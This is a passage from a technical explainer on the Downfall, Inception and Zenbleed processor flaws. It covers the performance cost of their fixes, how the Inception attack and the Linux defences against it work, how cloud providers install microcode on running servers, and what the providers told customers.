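Larabel, who runs tests for the Linux publication Phoronix, published the first independent results the day after the announcement. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show* summarised them by processor.

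| Processor | Program | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two Xeon Platinum 8380 (Ice Lake) | OSPRay, image rendering | Up to 34% |
| Two Xeon Platinum 8380 (Ice Lake) | DeepSparse and NCNN, AI; QMCPACK, physics simulation | Up to 17% |
| Two Xeon Platinum 8380 (Ice Lake) | OpenVKL, volume rendering | About 6% |
| Xeon Gold 6226R (Cascade Lake) | OSPRay | Up to 33% |
| Xeon Gold 6226R (Cascade Lake) | DeepSparse | Up to 20% |
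| Core i7-1165G7 (Tiger Lake) | OSPRay | 19% to 39% |
| Core i7-1165G7 (Tiger Lake) | OpenVKL | 11% |

Larabel and Tom's Hardware both concluded that the losses were smaller than Intel's maximum. This is true if Intel meant that a program could lose half its speed. But "overhead" can also mean extra running time, and a program that takes 50 per cent longer loses only a third of its speed. By that measure, the worst result for OSPRay exceeded Intel's estimate.

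The table doesn't show what a typical customer lost, because Larabel deliberately reported programs that the fix had slowed. Even a program that uses vector instructions heavily slows down only if it uses gather in code that runs very often. Phoronix's later test, *The Downfall Mitigation Impact For Xeon E-2300 Series On Linux 6.5*, found that a small server lost about 9 per cent of its performance on affected programs, which again included AI software.

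Turning the protection off restored the lost speed in that test, but it may not do so everywhere. Red Hat warns that on Skylake chips the update also slows CLWB, an instruction that writes data from the cache back to memory, and that this slowdown remains even with the protection off.

### The customers' lawsuit

In November 2023, customers sued Intel over Downfall in a federal court in California. In their complaint, *Smith v. Intel* (2023), they alleged that Intel had received a direct warning that its AVX instructions were vulnerable to attacks like Spectre and Meltdown. They argued that Intel had knowingly sold them flawed processors, and that the only fix could slow them by up to 50 per cent.

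Judge Haywood S. Gilliam Jr. dismissed the customers' claims under three California laws on false advertising, unfair competition and consumer protection, Courthouse News reported by April 2025 in *Intel ducks class action false advertising claims over slow CPUs*. The ruling barred the customers from pursuing these claims as a nationwide class action but left room for claims under individual states' laws.

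## Inception: misdirected returns in AMD Zen processors

Inception (CVE-2023-20569) lets an attacker choose which part of the operating system's memory to read, whereas Zenbleed and Downfall mostly leak whatever data happens to pass through a shared part of the core. Daniël Trujillo, Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich discovered the flaw, which AMD calls speculative return stack overflow (SRSO). It affects the Zen 1 to Zen 4 designs. The public vulnerability catalogue GCVE (2023) lists the first four generations of EPYC server chips as affected.

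### How the processor predicts returns

Programs consist largely of functions, pieces of code that other code can call. A call instruction stores the address of the instruction after it in memory, then jumps to the function. When the function finishes, a return instruction fetches that address and jumps to it.

Waiting for memory at every return would be slow, so the processor also keeps its own short list of return addresses, called the return predictor. Each call adds an address to the top of the list, and each return removes the top one. The processor starts executing instructions at that address and later checks whether it was correct. The list holds 31 addresses on Zen 1 and Zen 2, and 32 on Zen 3 and Zen 4.

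A second store, the branch target buffer, records the location, type and destination of branches. AMD's chips use it before they have decoded an instruction, so they must predict even the instruction's type. If the prediction is wrong, the processor may briefly treat another instruction, such as an addition, as a jump or a call. Trujillo and colleagues call this phantom speculation.

An attacker can cause such wrong guesses because the buffer sometimes treats two addresses as the same. A jump in the attacker's program can therefore create a prediction for an address in the kernel. After Spectre, chip makers and Linux developers introduced several defences against this. Some clear predictions when a program hands control to the kernel, while others stop the kernel from using predictions that came from ordinary programs. They all depend on the attacker having to plant the false prediction before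 the kernel takes over.

### How Inception plants a false return address

The researchers found a way to change the return predictor after the kernel has taken over, while the processor is running ahead on a wrong guess. They call the general method "training in transient execution". Inception uses it as follows:

1. The attacker's program runs a jump and a call at addresses that the branch target buffer confuses with two places in the kernel, A and B. The buffer now contains a false jump from A to B, and a false call at B that leads back to B.
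2. The program asks the kernel for an ordinary service, such as sending a message over the network. While providing it, the kernel reaches A.
3. The processor follows the false jump to B. The prediction there is for a call, so the processor puts the address just after B on the return predictor's list. Since the false call leads back to B, the processor adds the same address again and again.
4. The processor decodes the real instruction at A, which isn't a jump to B, and goes back. The false addresses have already overwritten part of the list.
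5. The kernel reaches a genuine return. The processor takes a false address from the list and runs ahead at the code just after B. The attacker has chosen B so that this code reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache.

The attacker has to find a suitable piece of code already in the kernel, and then recovers the secret from the cache, as in the Spectre example.

Two newer protections failed to stop this. A control bit on Zen 2 should prevent the processor from acting on a predicted branch where no branch exists. Automatic IBRS, a Zen 4 feature, should keep the kernel from running ahead to destinations that an ordinary program planted. The researchers think both prevent the processor from executing code at the false destination but not from looking up the prediction, which is enough to change the return predictor.

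AMD's chips can partly recover from false return addresses by reusing older entries that the wrong guess didn't touch, so the attacker has to overwrite many entries at once. On Zen 1 and Zen 2, the false call fills about 18 of the list's 31 entries, which isn't enough. But when both threads of a core are busy, each gets a list of only 15 entries, and the attacker can overwrite them all. The published attack on these chips therefore depends on SMT.

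On Zen 4, the attacker doesn't need the second thread. The top eight addresses on the list are still correct and the next 16 are false, so the attack works only from a point in the kernel with enough returns left to reach the false ones. On Zen 3, 17 correct addresses are followed by one false one.

### What the researchers tested

The researchers tested six AMD processors, which covered every design from Zen 1 to Zen 4 and included two EPYC server chips. On all six, calls that the processor ran only because of a wrong guess changed the return predictor. This didn't happen on the seven Intel processors they tested. Wrong guesses could still change the branch target buffer on the Intel chips, except on the low-power cores of the two newest, so the researchers warned that other attacks of this kind might be possible on Intel processors.

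The researchers carried out the complete attack on a Zen 2 server chip and a Zen 4 desktop chip, both running Linux with all its defences turned on. Linux places the kernel at a random location each time the machine starts, so the attack first had to find it. They ran the attack 50 times on each machine, restarting the machine each time. In a separate test, they searched memory ten times for the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password.

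| | Zen 2 (EPYC 7252) | Zen 4 (Ryzen 7 7700X) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the kernel's location | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Median time to find it | 5.5 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Leak rate | 126 bytes per second | 39 bytes per second |
| Accuracy of the leaked data | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| Searches that leaked the scrambled password | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Median time to leak it | 11 minutes 38 seconds | 40 minutes |

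At 39 bytes per second, reading all 16 GB of the Zen 4 machine's memory would take more than ten years. The password search was much faster because the attackers knew what to look for and ran the attack on all eight cores at once. An attacker who wants an encryption key would also need some way to recognise it or guess where it is.

The researchers did not complete the attack on Zen 3. They could misdirect a return, but found no kernel code that would leak data if the return landed there. They noted that other versions of Linux might contain such code, so their failure doesn't show that Zen 3 servers were safe.

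In all these attacks, an ordinary program targeted the kernel of the same machine. The researchers didn't demonstrate an attack from a guest on its host, which is the case that matters most to a cloud provider. AMD and the Linux developers still built protection against it. A related attack, VMScape, later read a host's memory from a guest on Zen 4 at 32 bytes per second, according to Kaspersky.

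### Why Zen 3 and Zen 4 need new microcode

The indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB) is a processor command that clears old branch predictions. An operating system can use it when a core switches between programs, and a hypervisor can use it when a core switches between guests. If it cleared every prediction, it would remove the false jump and the false call that Inception needs.

Trujillo and colleagues became suspicious when they timed the barrier. It took 1,306 clock cycles on Zen 2 and more than 8,000 on Zen 1, but only 738 on Zen 3 and 962 on Zen 4. Further tests showed that on Zen 3 and Zen 4 it no longer cleared predictions for direct branches, whose destination is written into the instruction. An attacker could therefore plant all the false predictions with direct branches, and the barrier would not remove them.

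AMD's microcode update extends the barrier on Zen 3 and Zen 4 so that it also clears predictions about branch type. The update adds a second command that does only the narrower clearing, for systems that don't need protection from Inception. AMD's *Technical Update Regarding Speculative Return Stack Overflow* (2024) describes both.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD 'Inception' Vulnerability Affects Zen 3 and 4* quotes AMD as saying that Zen 1 and Zen 2 customers didn't need a patch because these designs already clear branch types. But the faster of the two complete attacks was on a Zen 2 server chip with every existing defence turned on. Zen 1 and Zen 2 chips don't need new microcode for Inception, but they do need an updated operating system or hypervisor that protects the kernel or the host.

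Microcode alone isn't enough on the newer chips either. The improved barrier has no effect until software uses it, and using it between programs doesn't stop a program from attacking the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO)*, a machine with the new microcode but no further protection is safe from attacks between programs and between guests, but not from attacks on the kernel or the host. If the machine has the further protection but not the new microcode, the kernel is safe but programs may still be able to attack each other.

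AMD offered the microcode separately or as part of a BIOS update. Tom's Hardware reported at the time of the disclosure that some updates would arrive in August 2023, while others might take until December.

Even with the new microcode, Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips don't set the flags that show the better barrier is available, so AMD asks hypervisor makers to supply these flags to guests. Without them, a guest may not use the better barrier between its own programs, even if the provider has installed the microcode.

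In November 2022, AMD's *IBPB and Return Stack Buffer Interactions* had already warned of another gap in the barrier, which might leave old return predictions in place. The affected products included the first three generations of EPYC. AMD advised makers of operating systems and hypervisors to take additional steps in software whenever they relied on the barrier to clear those predictions.

### Three ways to protect a Linux machine

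Linux uses "safe return" by default. It makes sure that the kernel never uses false addresses in the return predictor, rather than trying to keep them out. Every return in the kernel becomes a jump to one short routine, which Trujillo and Yan describe in *TONTOU*. The routine first makes a call, which puts a harmless address on top of the predictor's list. It then removes the matching address from the program's own record in memory and carries out the return. The processor runs ahead to the harmless address, where there is nothing to leak, then corrects itself and goes to the right address.

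The routine also needs protection, because an attacker could plant false predictions for the routine's instructions. Linux removes these each time a program enters the kernel. On Zen 1 and Zen 2, the processor runs the same bytes from a different starting point, where they form a different instruction, which overwrites the false predictions. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, Linux runs code at another address that the branch target buffer does not distinguish from the routine's address.

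With safe return, the processor mispredicts every return in the kernel, so administrators can check that the protection works by comparing the number of returns with the number of mispredictions. In the documentation's example, the processor counted 137,167 kernel returns and 137,173 mispredictions in ten seconds, a difference due to a small counting error. With the protection off, it mispredicted only 4,074 of 201,627 returns, or about 2 per cent.

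The second choice is to use the barrier every time control passes to the kernel or from a guest to the host. This removes the false predictions before the kernel can use them, but the processor then has to rebuild useful ones. The developers of the Xen hypervisor had already made this their default in 2022 because they expected an earlier fix for misdirected returns to fail, and Inception showed that they were right.

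The third choice, meant for cloud providers, uses the barrier only on a VM exit, when a guest stops running and the hypervisor takes over.

| Linux setting | Protects the kernel from ordinary programs | Protects the host from guests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe return (default) | Yes | Yes |
| Barrier on every entry to the kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Barrier on VM exit | No | Yes |
| New microcode only | No | No |

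A cloud provider can use any of the first three settings to protect a host from its guests. The barrier on VM exit is enough if the provider trusts every program that runs directly on the host. If customers can run programs there outside a virtual machine, the provider needs one of the first two settings.

To protect guests from each other, the hypervisor has to use the barrier when a core switches from one guest to the next. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, this works only with the new microcode. Providers that give each guest its own cores rarely need this, but they still have to protect the host.

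AMD's 2024 paper describes a control bit, absent from all chips up to Zen 4, that protects the host from guests. Where the bit is available, Linux uses it instead of the barrier on VM exit because it slows the system much less. The next design, Zen 6, keeps branch predictions from different contexts separate, which protects against both VMScape and Inception, according to 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026).

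### How much speed each choice costs

Trujillo and colleagues measured the overhead of using the barrier on every kernel entry. They ran UnixBench, a set of 12 tests, five times with and without the barrier. The table shows their overhead figures converted to lost speed.

| Processor | Loss on one core | Loss on all cores |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 5 1600X (Zen 1) | 71% | 66% |
| Ryzen 5 2600X (Zen 1+) | 69% | 65% |
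| EPYC 7252 (Zen 2) | 56% | 48% |
| Ryzen 5 5600G (Zen 3) | 26% | 23% |
| Ryzen 7 7700X (Zen 4) | 37% | 47% |

The figures for Zen 1 and Zen 1+ are for machines with SMT on. Full protection on these chips would also require turning SMT off, because a program on the second thread could otherwise plant new predictions after the barrier cleared the old ones.

The lower performance losses on Zen 3 and Zen 4 are misleading because the researchers measured them before AMD's update, when the barrier on these chips did less work and didn't stop Inception. The complete barrier probably slows them more. The loss also depends on how often a program enters the kernel, so software that mostly calculates should slow down by less than these averages.

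Safe return also slows the machine somewhat, depending on the workload, but the Linux documentation doesn't give any figures. Administrators can turn the protection off if they trust all the programs on the machine, but a cloud provider can't trust every program its customers run.

The slowdown from the barrier on VM exit depends on how often guests hand control to the hypervisor. Based on the researchers' timing for Zen 2, the barrier itself would take roughly 0.4 per cent of a core's time if the core runs at 3 billion cycles per second and its guest exits 10,000 times per second. The total loss would be higher because the processor also has to rebuild its predictions after each exit. A guest that exits much more often, for example because it handles a lot of network traffic, could lose considerably more.

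### Later attacks on the fixes

In November 2024, AMD announced that Google's security team had found a new way to exploit Inception on Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD believed its 2023 fixes still worked against the new method, according to a notice reproduced by the server manufacturer MiTAC Computing.

Safe return itself failed in 2026. Trujillo, by then at MIT, and Mengjia Yan noticed a gap of only two instructions between when the routine puts the harmless address on the list and when the processor uses it. But a processor can be interrupted almost anywhere, and an ordinary program can set a timer that causes an interrupt. If the interrupt falls in the gap, the attacker can use Inception to put a false address back on the list while the kernel handles the interrupt.

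Hitting such a small gap takes many attempts. The attacker can improve the odds by removing the routine from the cache, which makes the processor take longer over it. With the kernel service Trujillo and Yan chose, between 5 and 12 per cent of attempts hit the gap, and about 2 per cent hit it while the attacker also controlled the values needed to leak data.

On a Zen 2 machine with current defences, the attack leaked 5.47 bytes per second with about 92 per cent accuracy. It located the password file in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. The original attack leaked 126 bytes per second on Zen 2, but the slower rate is still enough to steal a password file or a short key.

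Trujillo and Yan couldn't repeat the attack on Zen 4, where Inception normally leaves the top of the list intact. They pointed to later research showing that the whole list can be overwritten on Zen 3 and Zen 4 under certain conditions, so those chips may not be safe either. In their experiments, as in the original Inception tests, an ordinary program attacked the kernel, rather than a guest attacking its host.

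The researchers told AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026 and the Linux developers in March. They also worked with AMD to warn cloud providers before the patch came out, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses in your computer's processor*. The public learned of the problem on 6 August, when AMD published *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026). AMD attributed the weakness to the way Linux implements safe return and listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected.

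Linux released its fix the same day. *ChangeLog 6.18.43* (2026) contains the change, which Borislav Petkov of AMD had written by 2 June. If an interrupt arrives during the safe-return routine, the kernel now completes the routine's work another way and doesn't run the exposed return. The fix is entirely in software, so a provider that uses safe return has to update the Linux kernel on its hosts but doesn't need new microcode from AMD.

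## How a provider installs a processor fix on running servers

The fixes of 2023 relied mostly on new microcode, which providers had to install on servers that were busy running customers' programs.

A provider's deployment time runs from the day it receives a usable fix to the day it has installed the fix on every affected host. A host's exposure window runs from the public disclosure of the flaw until the provider installs the fix on that host. If the provider finishes during the embargo, its hosts have no exposure window, however long the deployment took.

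### From the chip maker to the last host

A large provider may get microcode from the chip maker during the embargo, as Google did when AMD sent it a beta version for Zenbleed. Other providers get it from the maker of their servers or operating system, often after the flaw is disclosed.

The processor checks a digital signature before it accepts new microcode, but this check can be flawed. Xen Project's *Xen Security Notice 2 (CVE-2024-35347) AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) describes a weakness that let outsiders sign microcode for some AMD processors. Xen's developers knew of four microcode files signed this way, all fairly harmless, and of a tool that could sign any microcode. They changed the development version of Xen to compare each file with a list of fingerprints from sources they trusted.

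The provider then has to test that the fix stops the leak and hasn't added new faults, like the one in Xen's first Zenbleed patch. It also has to measure slowdowns on the kinds of programs its customers run. The Downfall fix slowed some programs far more than others, so an average would hide the slowdown for the worst-affected customers.

Some faults are too rare to show up in a laboratory. If a new microcode version crashed one host in 10,000 each day, a week's trial on 100 hosts would have only about a 7 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a provider with 200,000 hosts would have 20 crashes a day. Providers therefore typically start with a few hosts and widen the rollout in steps, watching for crashes after each one. They also avoid updating every region at once, because many customers keep a second copy of their service in another region and a bad update to both regions could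 take down both copies.

The last few hosts can take much longer to update than the rest. Some run virtual machines that the provider can't move, and on others the update fails or a customer has postponed the maintenance. Hosts that were switched off during the rollout need the fix before they go back into service.

### Three ways to load microcode

A processor loses its microcode update when the power goes off, so the firmware or the operating system has to load it again at each start.

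| Route | When the new microcode takes effect | Effect on guests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Before the operating system starts | Full reboot of the host | The server's manufacturer has to prepare the update |
| Early loading | At the beginning of the operating system's start | Restart of the host's software | The host still has to restart |
| Late loading | While the host is running | Short pause | The host may hang or behave unpredictably |

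A firmware update applies the fix before any other software runs. Vates (2026), which makes the Xen-based virtualisation system XCP-ng, still recommends updating the firmware and offers separate microcode only as a convenience. But firmware can arrive months after the microcode, as happened with the Zenbleed fix for Rome servers.

Sometimes the firmware with a fix arrives before the flaw is public. According to the Xen Project, AMD had included the new microcode for a Zen 3 and Zen 4 flaw in firmware from about December 2024, and the flaw became public in 2025. Owners who had installed that firmware already had the microcode, but they still needed a new version of Xen to use it.

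Early and late loading don't depend on the server's manufacturer. *The Linux Microcode Loader*, by Yu, Petkov and Raj, part of the kernel documentation as of May 2026, explains both. For early loading, an administrator puts the microcode in the initrd, a file that Linux reads when it begins to boot. Linux updates one processor core first and the others as they start. Administrators can also build the microcode into the kernel, but then they must rebuild the kernel for every microcode update.

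For late loading, an administrator installs the microcode files and writes the number 1 to a control file. The host and its guests keep running, apart from a short pause. Linux has turned this option off by default since version 5.19, released in 2022, so a provider that wants it has to enable it when building the kernel.

### Why Linux discourages late loading

The two threads of a core share the part that receives microcode, so when one thread loads an update, the other may be in the middle of an instruction that the update is changing. Microcode also provides some processor settings, which disappear briefly during the update. If the other thread tries to use one then, the processor reports an error.

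Linux therefore makes every thread on the machine stop its normal work and wait in a loop until the update is complete. This keeps out ordinary interrupts, but Yu and colleagues list three kinds that the kernel can't hold back:

- Machine checks report hardware errors. Some Intel processors send them to every thread, and the machine shuts down if a thread fails to respond.
- System management interrupts hand control to the firmware. They are unlikely to do harm, because the second thread stops at the first instruction of the firmware's routine.
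- Non-maskable interrupts can pull the second thread out of its loop during the update, with unpredictable results.

The length of the pause also matters. Bae (2024), in *x86/microcode/intel*, removed an unnecessary step that emptied the cache before each update on Intel processors. This step took between 1 and 3.5 times as long as the update, so removing it cut the total time by about half or more.

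New microcode may also remove a feature that running software already uses. A kernel that starts with the new microcode does not detect the feature, but a kernel that is already running may try to use it and fail. Yu and colleagues give the example of an update from version 1 straight to version 3, when version 2 had removed a feature. They write that there is basically no way to declare an update suitable for late loading.

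A Linux kernel change from October 2023, archived on Patchew, partly addresses this problem. It lets the microcode file specify the oldest version from which a running machine can safely update, and administrators can set Linux to refuse any late update that fails this check. The change came too late for the summer of 2023, and its text still includes a warning that cores may lock up after late loading.

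A cloud provider is better placed to take these risks than most server owners. It has many identical servers, so it can test the exact change from one microcode version to another before trying it on hosts with customers. It also has more to gain, because late loading saves it from emptying or restarting each host.

### Control bits and live patches

Some fixes need no microcode. Ormandy's Zenbleed write-up includes a one-line command that sets the control bit on every core of a running Linux machine. The administrator doesn't have to restart anything and can undo the change just as quickly. The setting is lost when the machine restarts, so the administrator has to set it again or install a kernel that does so, such as the Linux release of 24 July.

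The bit was best used as a temporary measure. The Xen developer Andrew Cooper wrote in the oss-sec thread *Xen Security Advisory 433 v3 (CVE-2023-20593)* that the microcode performs far better than the bit. Xen therefore clears the bit on Zen 2 hosts that have the new microcode, as Linux does.

A provider can also change the hypervisor's code while the hypervisor is running, which is called live patching or hot patching. Microsoft explains that the system puts a new version of a function in memory and sends all new calls to it. Microsoft Azure installs the vast majority of its host updates this way and reports no effect on customers.

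Live patching is most practical for changes to a few functions. Safe return, the default protection against Inception in Linux, changes every return in the kernel, so it would probably be very hard to add to a running host. The barrier on VM exit should be easier to add, because it affects only the point where control passes from a guest to the hypervisor.

### What each flaw required

| Flaw | New microcode | Change to the hypervisor | Can the provider stop the leak without a restart? |
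|---|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed | Yes, unless the control bit is set | Not needed | Yes |
| Downfall | Yes | Needed only to inform guests and to keep the new setting away from them | Yes |
| Inception on Zen 1 and Zen 2 | No | Needed, unless the hypervisor already had a suitable protection | Only with a live patch |
| Inception on Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Yes | Needed | Only with a live patch and late loading |

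Zenbleed was the easiest of the three flaws to block. A provider with Rome servers could load AMD's microcode on running hosts as soon as it had tested the update. If the microcode wasn't ready for some machines, the provider could protect them within minutes by setting the control bit, though this slowed them somewhat.

For Downfall, the only substitute for the microcode update was turning off AVX, which reduces performance. Xen's new versions did this automatically on vulnerable hosts that lacked the update. Hosts that have the update need no new settings, as Sneddon (2023) notes in the Linux change for Downfall, and Xen's developers confirmed that it works when loaded on a running host.

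Inception was harder to fix because the new microcode only improves a barrier that the hypervisor has to use. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, Xen had no protection until the microcode arrived. After that, an administrator could restart Xen with an existing option that uses the barrier each time a guest hands over control. Cooper (2023), in *x86/spec-ctrl*, made this the default on these chips. Cooper had written the change by 15 June, 54 days before it became public.

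Late loading alone would have left the host open to attack from its guests until the provider restarted or patched the hypervisor. Xen's advisories on Zenbleed and Downfall state that late loading is effective, but its advisory on Inception doesn't.

Xen had used the barrier by default on Zen 2 and older chips since 2022, so hosts with those chips seemed to need no fix. The Xen Project later found that a logic error had kept Xen from applying the barrier properly. A provider could therefore have finished installing every patch in August 2023 and recorded all its Xen hosts as repaired while all of them, including those with newer chips, were still exposed to Inception. Checking only that the patches were installed would not have revealed the problem.

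### How providers keep guests running

When a fix requires a restart, the least disruptive option is often live migration, which moves a running guest to another host. The system first copies the guest's memory and local storage while the guest keeps working. It then pauses the guest, copies what is left and resumes it on the new host. On Azure the pause usually lasts five seconds or less, according to Microsoft, which has used live migration for maintenance there since 2018. The guest keeps its open files and network connections, but Microsoft warns that it may run more slowly before or after the move.

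Live migration needs empty hosts with the fix already installed. The provider moves guests onto them, installs the fix on the hosts it has just emptied, and repeats the process. If one host in 20 is empty at the start, updating them all takes about 20 rounds.

Azure can also restart a host's operating system without moving its virtual machines, by suspending them in memory and resuming them afterwards. This doesn't work for firmware updates that need a full reboot, which would erase the memory. According to Azure's 2026 documentation, the pause usually lasts less than 10 seconds. It can last about 30 seconds, but no more than once every 18 months for general-purpose machines. More than 90 per cent of Azure's virtual machines support this kind of maintenance.

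The remaining guests have to stop. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*, also in a 2026 version, excludes bare-metal servers and most confidential virtual machines from live migration. The processor encrypts the memory of confidential virtual machines to hide it from the provider. Servers with GPUs are harder to empty because part of a guest's work is in the GPU's memory, which ordinary live migration doesn't copy. Google has to stop these guests, and gives 60 minutes' notice for most types of GPU. Azure's memory-preserving maintenance doesn't cover its N series, which has GPUs.

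Providers can reduce the inconvenience by letting customers choose when to install updates. Azure's maintenance control does this, and customers can combine the updates with maintenance of their own software. Azure makes an exception for serious security problems that may endanger the platform. Without this exception, a customer who chose a late date could prolong the danger to others on the same host.

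### What a customer can see from inside a guest

Linux keeps status files for many processor flaws in the folder /sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities, with one file per flaw. The Downfall file is called gather_data_sampling, and the Inception file is called spec_rstack_overflow. Zenbleed has no file. The table lists the most informative Downfall and Inception messages about a fix, with explanations based on the Linux kernel documentation.

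| Flaw | Message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Downfall | Vulnerable: No microcode | The microcode lacks the fix |
| Downfall | Mitigation: AVX disabled, no microcode | The microcode lacks the fix, so Linux has turned off AVX |
| Downfall | Mitigation: Microcode | The fix is active |
| Downfall | Mitigation: Microcode (locked) | The fix is active and nobody can turn it off |
| Downfall | Unknown: Dependent on hypervisor status | Linux is running in a guest and can't tell whether the host has the fix |
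| Inception | Vulnerable: Safe RET, no microcode | The kernel is protected, but programs may be able to attack each other |
| Inception | Mitigation: Safe RET | Both microcode and kernel protection are in place |
| Inception | Mitigation: IBPB on VMEXIT | The host is protected from its guests |

These messages are useful on a host or a bare-metal server, but they can be out of date. Linux sets them at boot, and loading microcode later doesn't change them, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Old Microcode*. A host that received the Downfall fix through late loading may therefore still display "Vulnerable: No microcode". Its administrator has to confirm the fix another way, such as by reading the microcode version on every core.

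The messages in a guest depend on what the hypervisor passes to it. Intel's Downfall microcode adds a flag that shows whether the fix is present, but many hypervisors didn't yet pass such flags to guests. Xen's developers had been working on this in public since March 2023, and the changes were so extensive that they issued four new versions of Xen instead of the usual patches. A guest on an older hypervisor would show the "Unknown" message even if the provider had fixed the host months earlier.

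The Inception messages in a guest can make the host seem less protected or more protected than it is. If the hypervisor doesn't pass on the flags for the improved barrier, a guest may report "no microcode" on a host that has the microcode. "Mitigation: Safe RET" means that the guest's kernel is protecting itself from programs inside the guest. It doesn't show whether the host is protected from other guests.

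The microcode version is no more reliable. Kelley (2024), in *Don't disable INVLPG if "incomplete Global INVLPG flushes" is fixed by microcode*, pointed out that Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, always reports the version to guests as 0xFFFFFFFF, the highest 32-bit number. Kelley was commenting on a Linux patch that would turn a processor feature back on if the microcode was new enough. On Hyper-V, that check would always succeed, whether or not the host had the fix. The patch's author would have preferred hypervisors to report zero, so that such checks would fail safely, but Kelley replied that changing Hyper-V now would cause compatibility problems.

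Even an accurate version number could soon be wrong, because a guest may move to a host with different microcode, as Wilk (2018) noted in a Linux patch after Spectre. The patch made Linux ignore the version in a guest and assume the provider was running the right one. Linux took the same approach when Hansen (2025), in *x86/cpu*, added a general warning about old Intel microcode. In a guest on an affected processor, the code for that warning always reports "Unknown: running under hypervisor".

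Customers could test the processor for Zenbleed directly by running Ormandy's demonstration program inside their guest. Any output means the core is still vulnerable. No output is weaker evidence that the core is fixed, because the leak depends on precise timing. The provider may also later move the guest to a host that it hasn't fixed.

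## What Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle published

Customers can't reliably check a host from inside a guest, so they depend on what the provider tells them. Amazon and Google published bulletins on all three flaws. Microsoft said publicly that it had protected Azure's hosts against Downfall, but searches of its current pages found no such statement for Zenbleed or Inception. Oracle's response is harder to establish.

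### Four kinds of statement

A provider's public record on a flaw can take four forms:

- "Not affected" means that the hosts don't have the flaw, or that something about them stops one customer from using it against another.
- "Already fixed" means that the provider has installed the fix on all the hosts it is talking about. The date of the notice is then the latest possible date of completion, and the provider may have finished weeks earlier.
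- "In progress" means that the provider has hosts that still need the fix.
- Silence means that the provider made no public statement that a search can find. The provider may have fixed its hosts without announcing it, told only some customers, or later taken the notice down. Silence is therefore not evidence that the hosts lacked the fix.

Customers could easily miss these differences, because a provider can tell them to do nothing in any of the first three cases. Google gave that instruction for one product whose servers had not yet received the Downfall fix.

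### Amazon revises its Zenbleed notice

AWS's bulletin on Zenbleed is dated 28 July 2023, 3:30 pm Pacific time, four days after Ormandy's announcement. This is probably the date of a revision, because AWS had already published an earlier version. In *Zenbleed: cross-process infoleak vulnerability in AMD Zen 2 Processors*, the cloud security company Wiz (2023) wrote that AWS would deploy the patch after testing it. Wiz later added that AWS had updated the notice and patched all its hosts.

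The news site SecurityWeek reported that Wiz posted a research note on Zenbleed on a Wednesday. If that note was the text that described AWS's plan, AWS was still testing the patch around 26 July, when Wiz published it, and finished by 28 July. SecurityWeek also reported Wiz's estimate that 62 per cent of AWS environments might be exposed. That figure counts customer environments with at least one Zen 2 machine, so it doesn't show what share of AWS's servers had the flaw.

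In the revised bulletin, AWS says that it has applied AMD's microcode to all machines in four families (C5a, C5ad, G4ad and G5) and that users don't need to do anything. AWS still labelled the bulletin "Important (requires attention)", but labelled its notices on Downfall and Inception "Informational".

While customers waited, Wiz advised those outside Google's cloud to identify their affected machines and secure them in other ways. It also suggested comparing the microcode version shown in a Linux guest with 0x0830107A, the newest version at the time. This check works only if the hypervisor shows guests the real version, and some don't.

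### Did Amazon's Nitro design protect customers?

AWS gave customers a second reason not to worry about Zenbleed, saying that the design of Nitro, its hypervisor for EC2, meant there was "no risk of cross-instance data access". AWS calls guests "instances". If AWS is right, no customer could have used Zenbleed to steal another's data, even before AWS installed the microcode.

AWS didn't say which part of the design provides this protection. The most likely explanation is that most EC2 guests don't share their cores. The exceptions are burstable guests, whose family names begin with T, and none of the four affected families is burstable. Wiz also accepted that an attacker on EC2 could reach data only within the same instance.

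AWS's claim concerns only data in other guests. AWS didn't discuss data that the hypervisor leaves in a core's registers, a kind of leak the Xen Project had warned about. How much this matters on EC2 depends on what data Nitro's hypervisor handles while it runs on a customer's core, which AWS didn't describe in the bulletin.

Nitro also does not separate the programs inside one guest. Wiz gave the example of containers, which are software packages that share one operating system. An attacker who could run code in one container might read data from others on the same machine. A company that ran containers for several of its own clients on a rented G5 machine therefore needed the microcode, even if Nitro kept its guest separate from those of other Amazon customers.

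AWS made the Nitro claim only for Zenbleed and didn't mention Nitro in its notices on Downfall and Inception. Private cores would be a weak defence against Inception, because a guest could also attack the hypervisor that serves it, and the two take turns on the same core. Against Downfall, private cores should prevent direct leaks between guests but not leaks from the host. AWS may have had these differences in mind, or it may have written the later notices to a different template.

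### Amazon on Downfall and Inception

AWS published its notice on Inception at 11:30 am Pacific time on 8 August and its notice on Downfall at 1 pm. The two are almost identical. In both, AWS says that its customers' data and instances "are not affected by this issue" and that customers don't need to act.

The AWS notices are closer to "already fixed" than to "not affected". AWS says that EC2 protects customer data "through microcode and software based mitigations", so its hosts were safe because AWS had protected them.

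AWS's Downfall and Inception bulletins are vaguer than its Zenbleed bulletin. AWS didn't list the affected families, say when it had installed the microcode, or state that every host had it. It wrote that it had built its infrastructure with "protections against this class of issues", but didn't distinguish these older protections from the new fixes. Customers could tell that AWS considered its service safe on 8 August, but not how long it had been safe.

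Both notices also cover Lambda, which runs short pieces of customers' code on demand, and Fargate, which runs their containers. Customers of these services don't manage the server's operating system, so they couldn't have installed a fix themselves.

Bare-metal customers got less help. The three summer bulletins contain no instructions like those AWS gave these customers for another Intel flaw in November 2023. Those instructions included the minimum microcode package for each of three Amazon Linux releases. Bare-metal customers may still have received the new microcode the next time they rebooted, but they couldn't learn that from the bulletins.

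### Google had found Zenbleed itself

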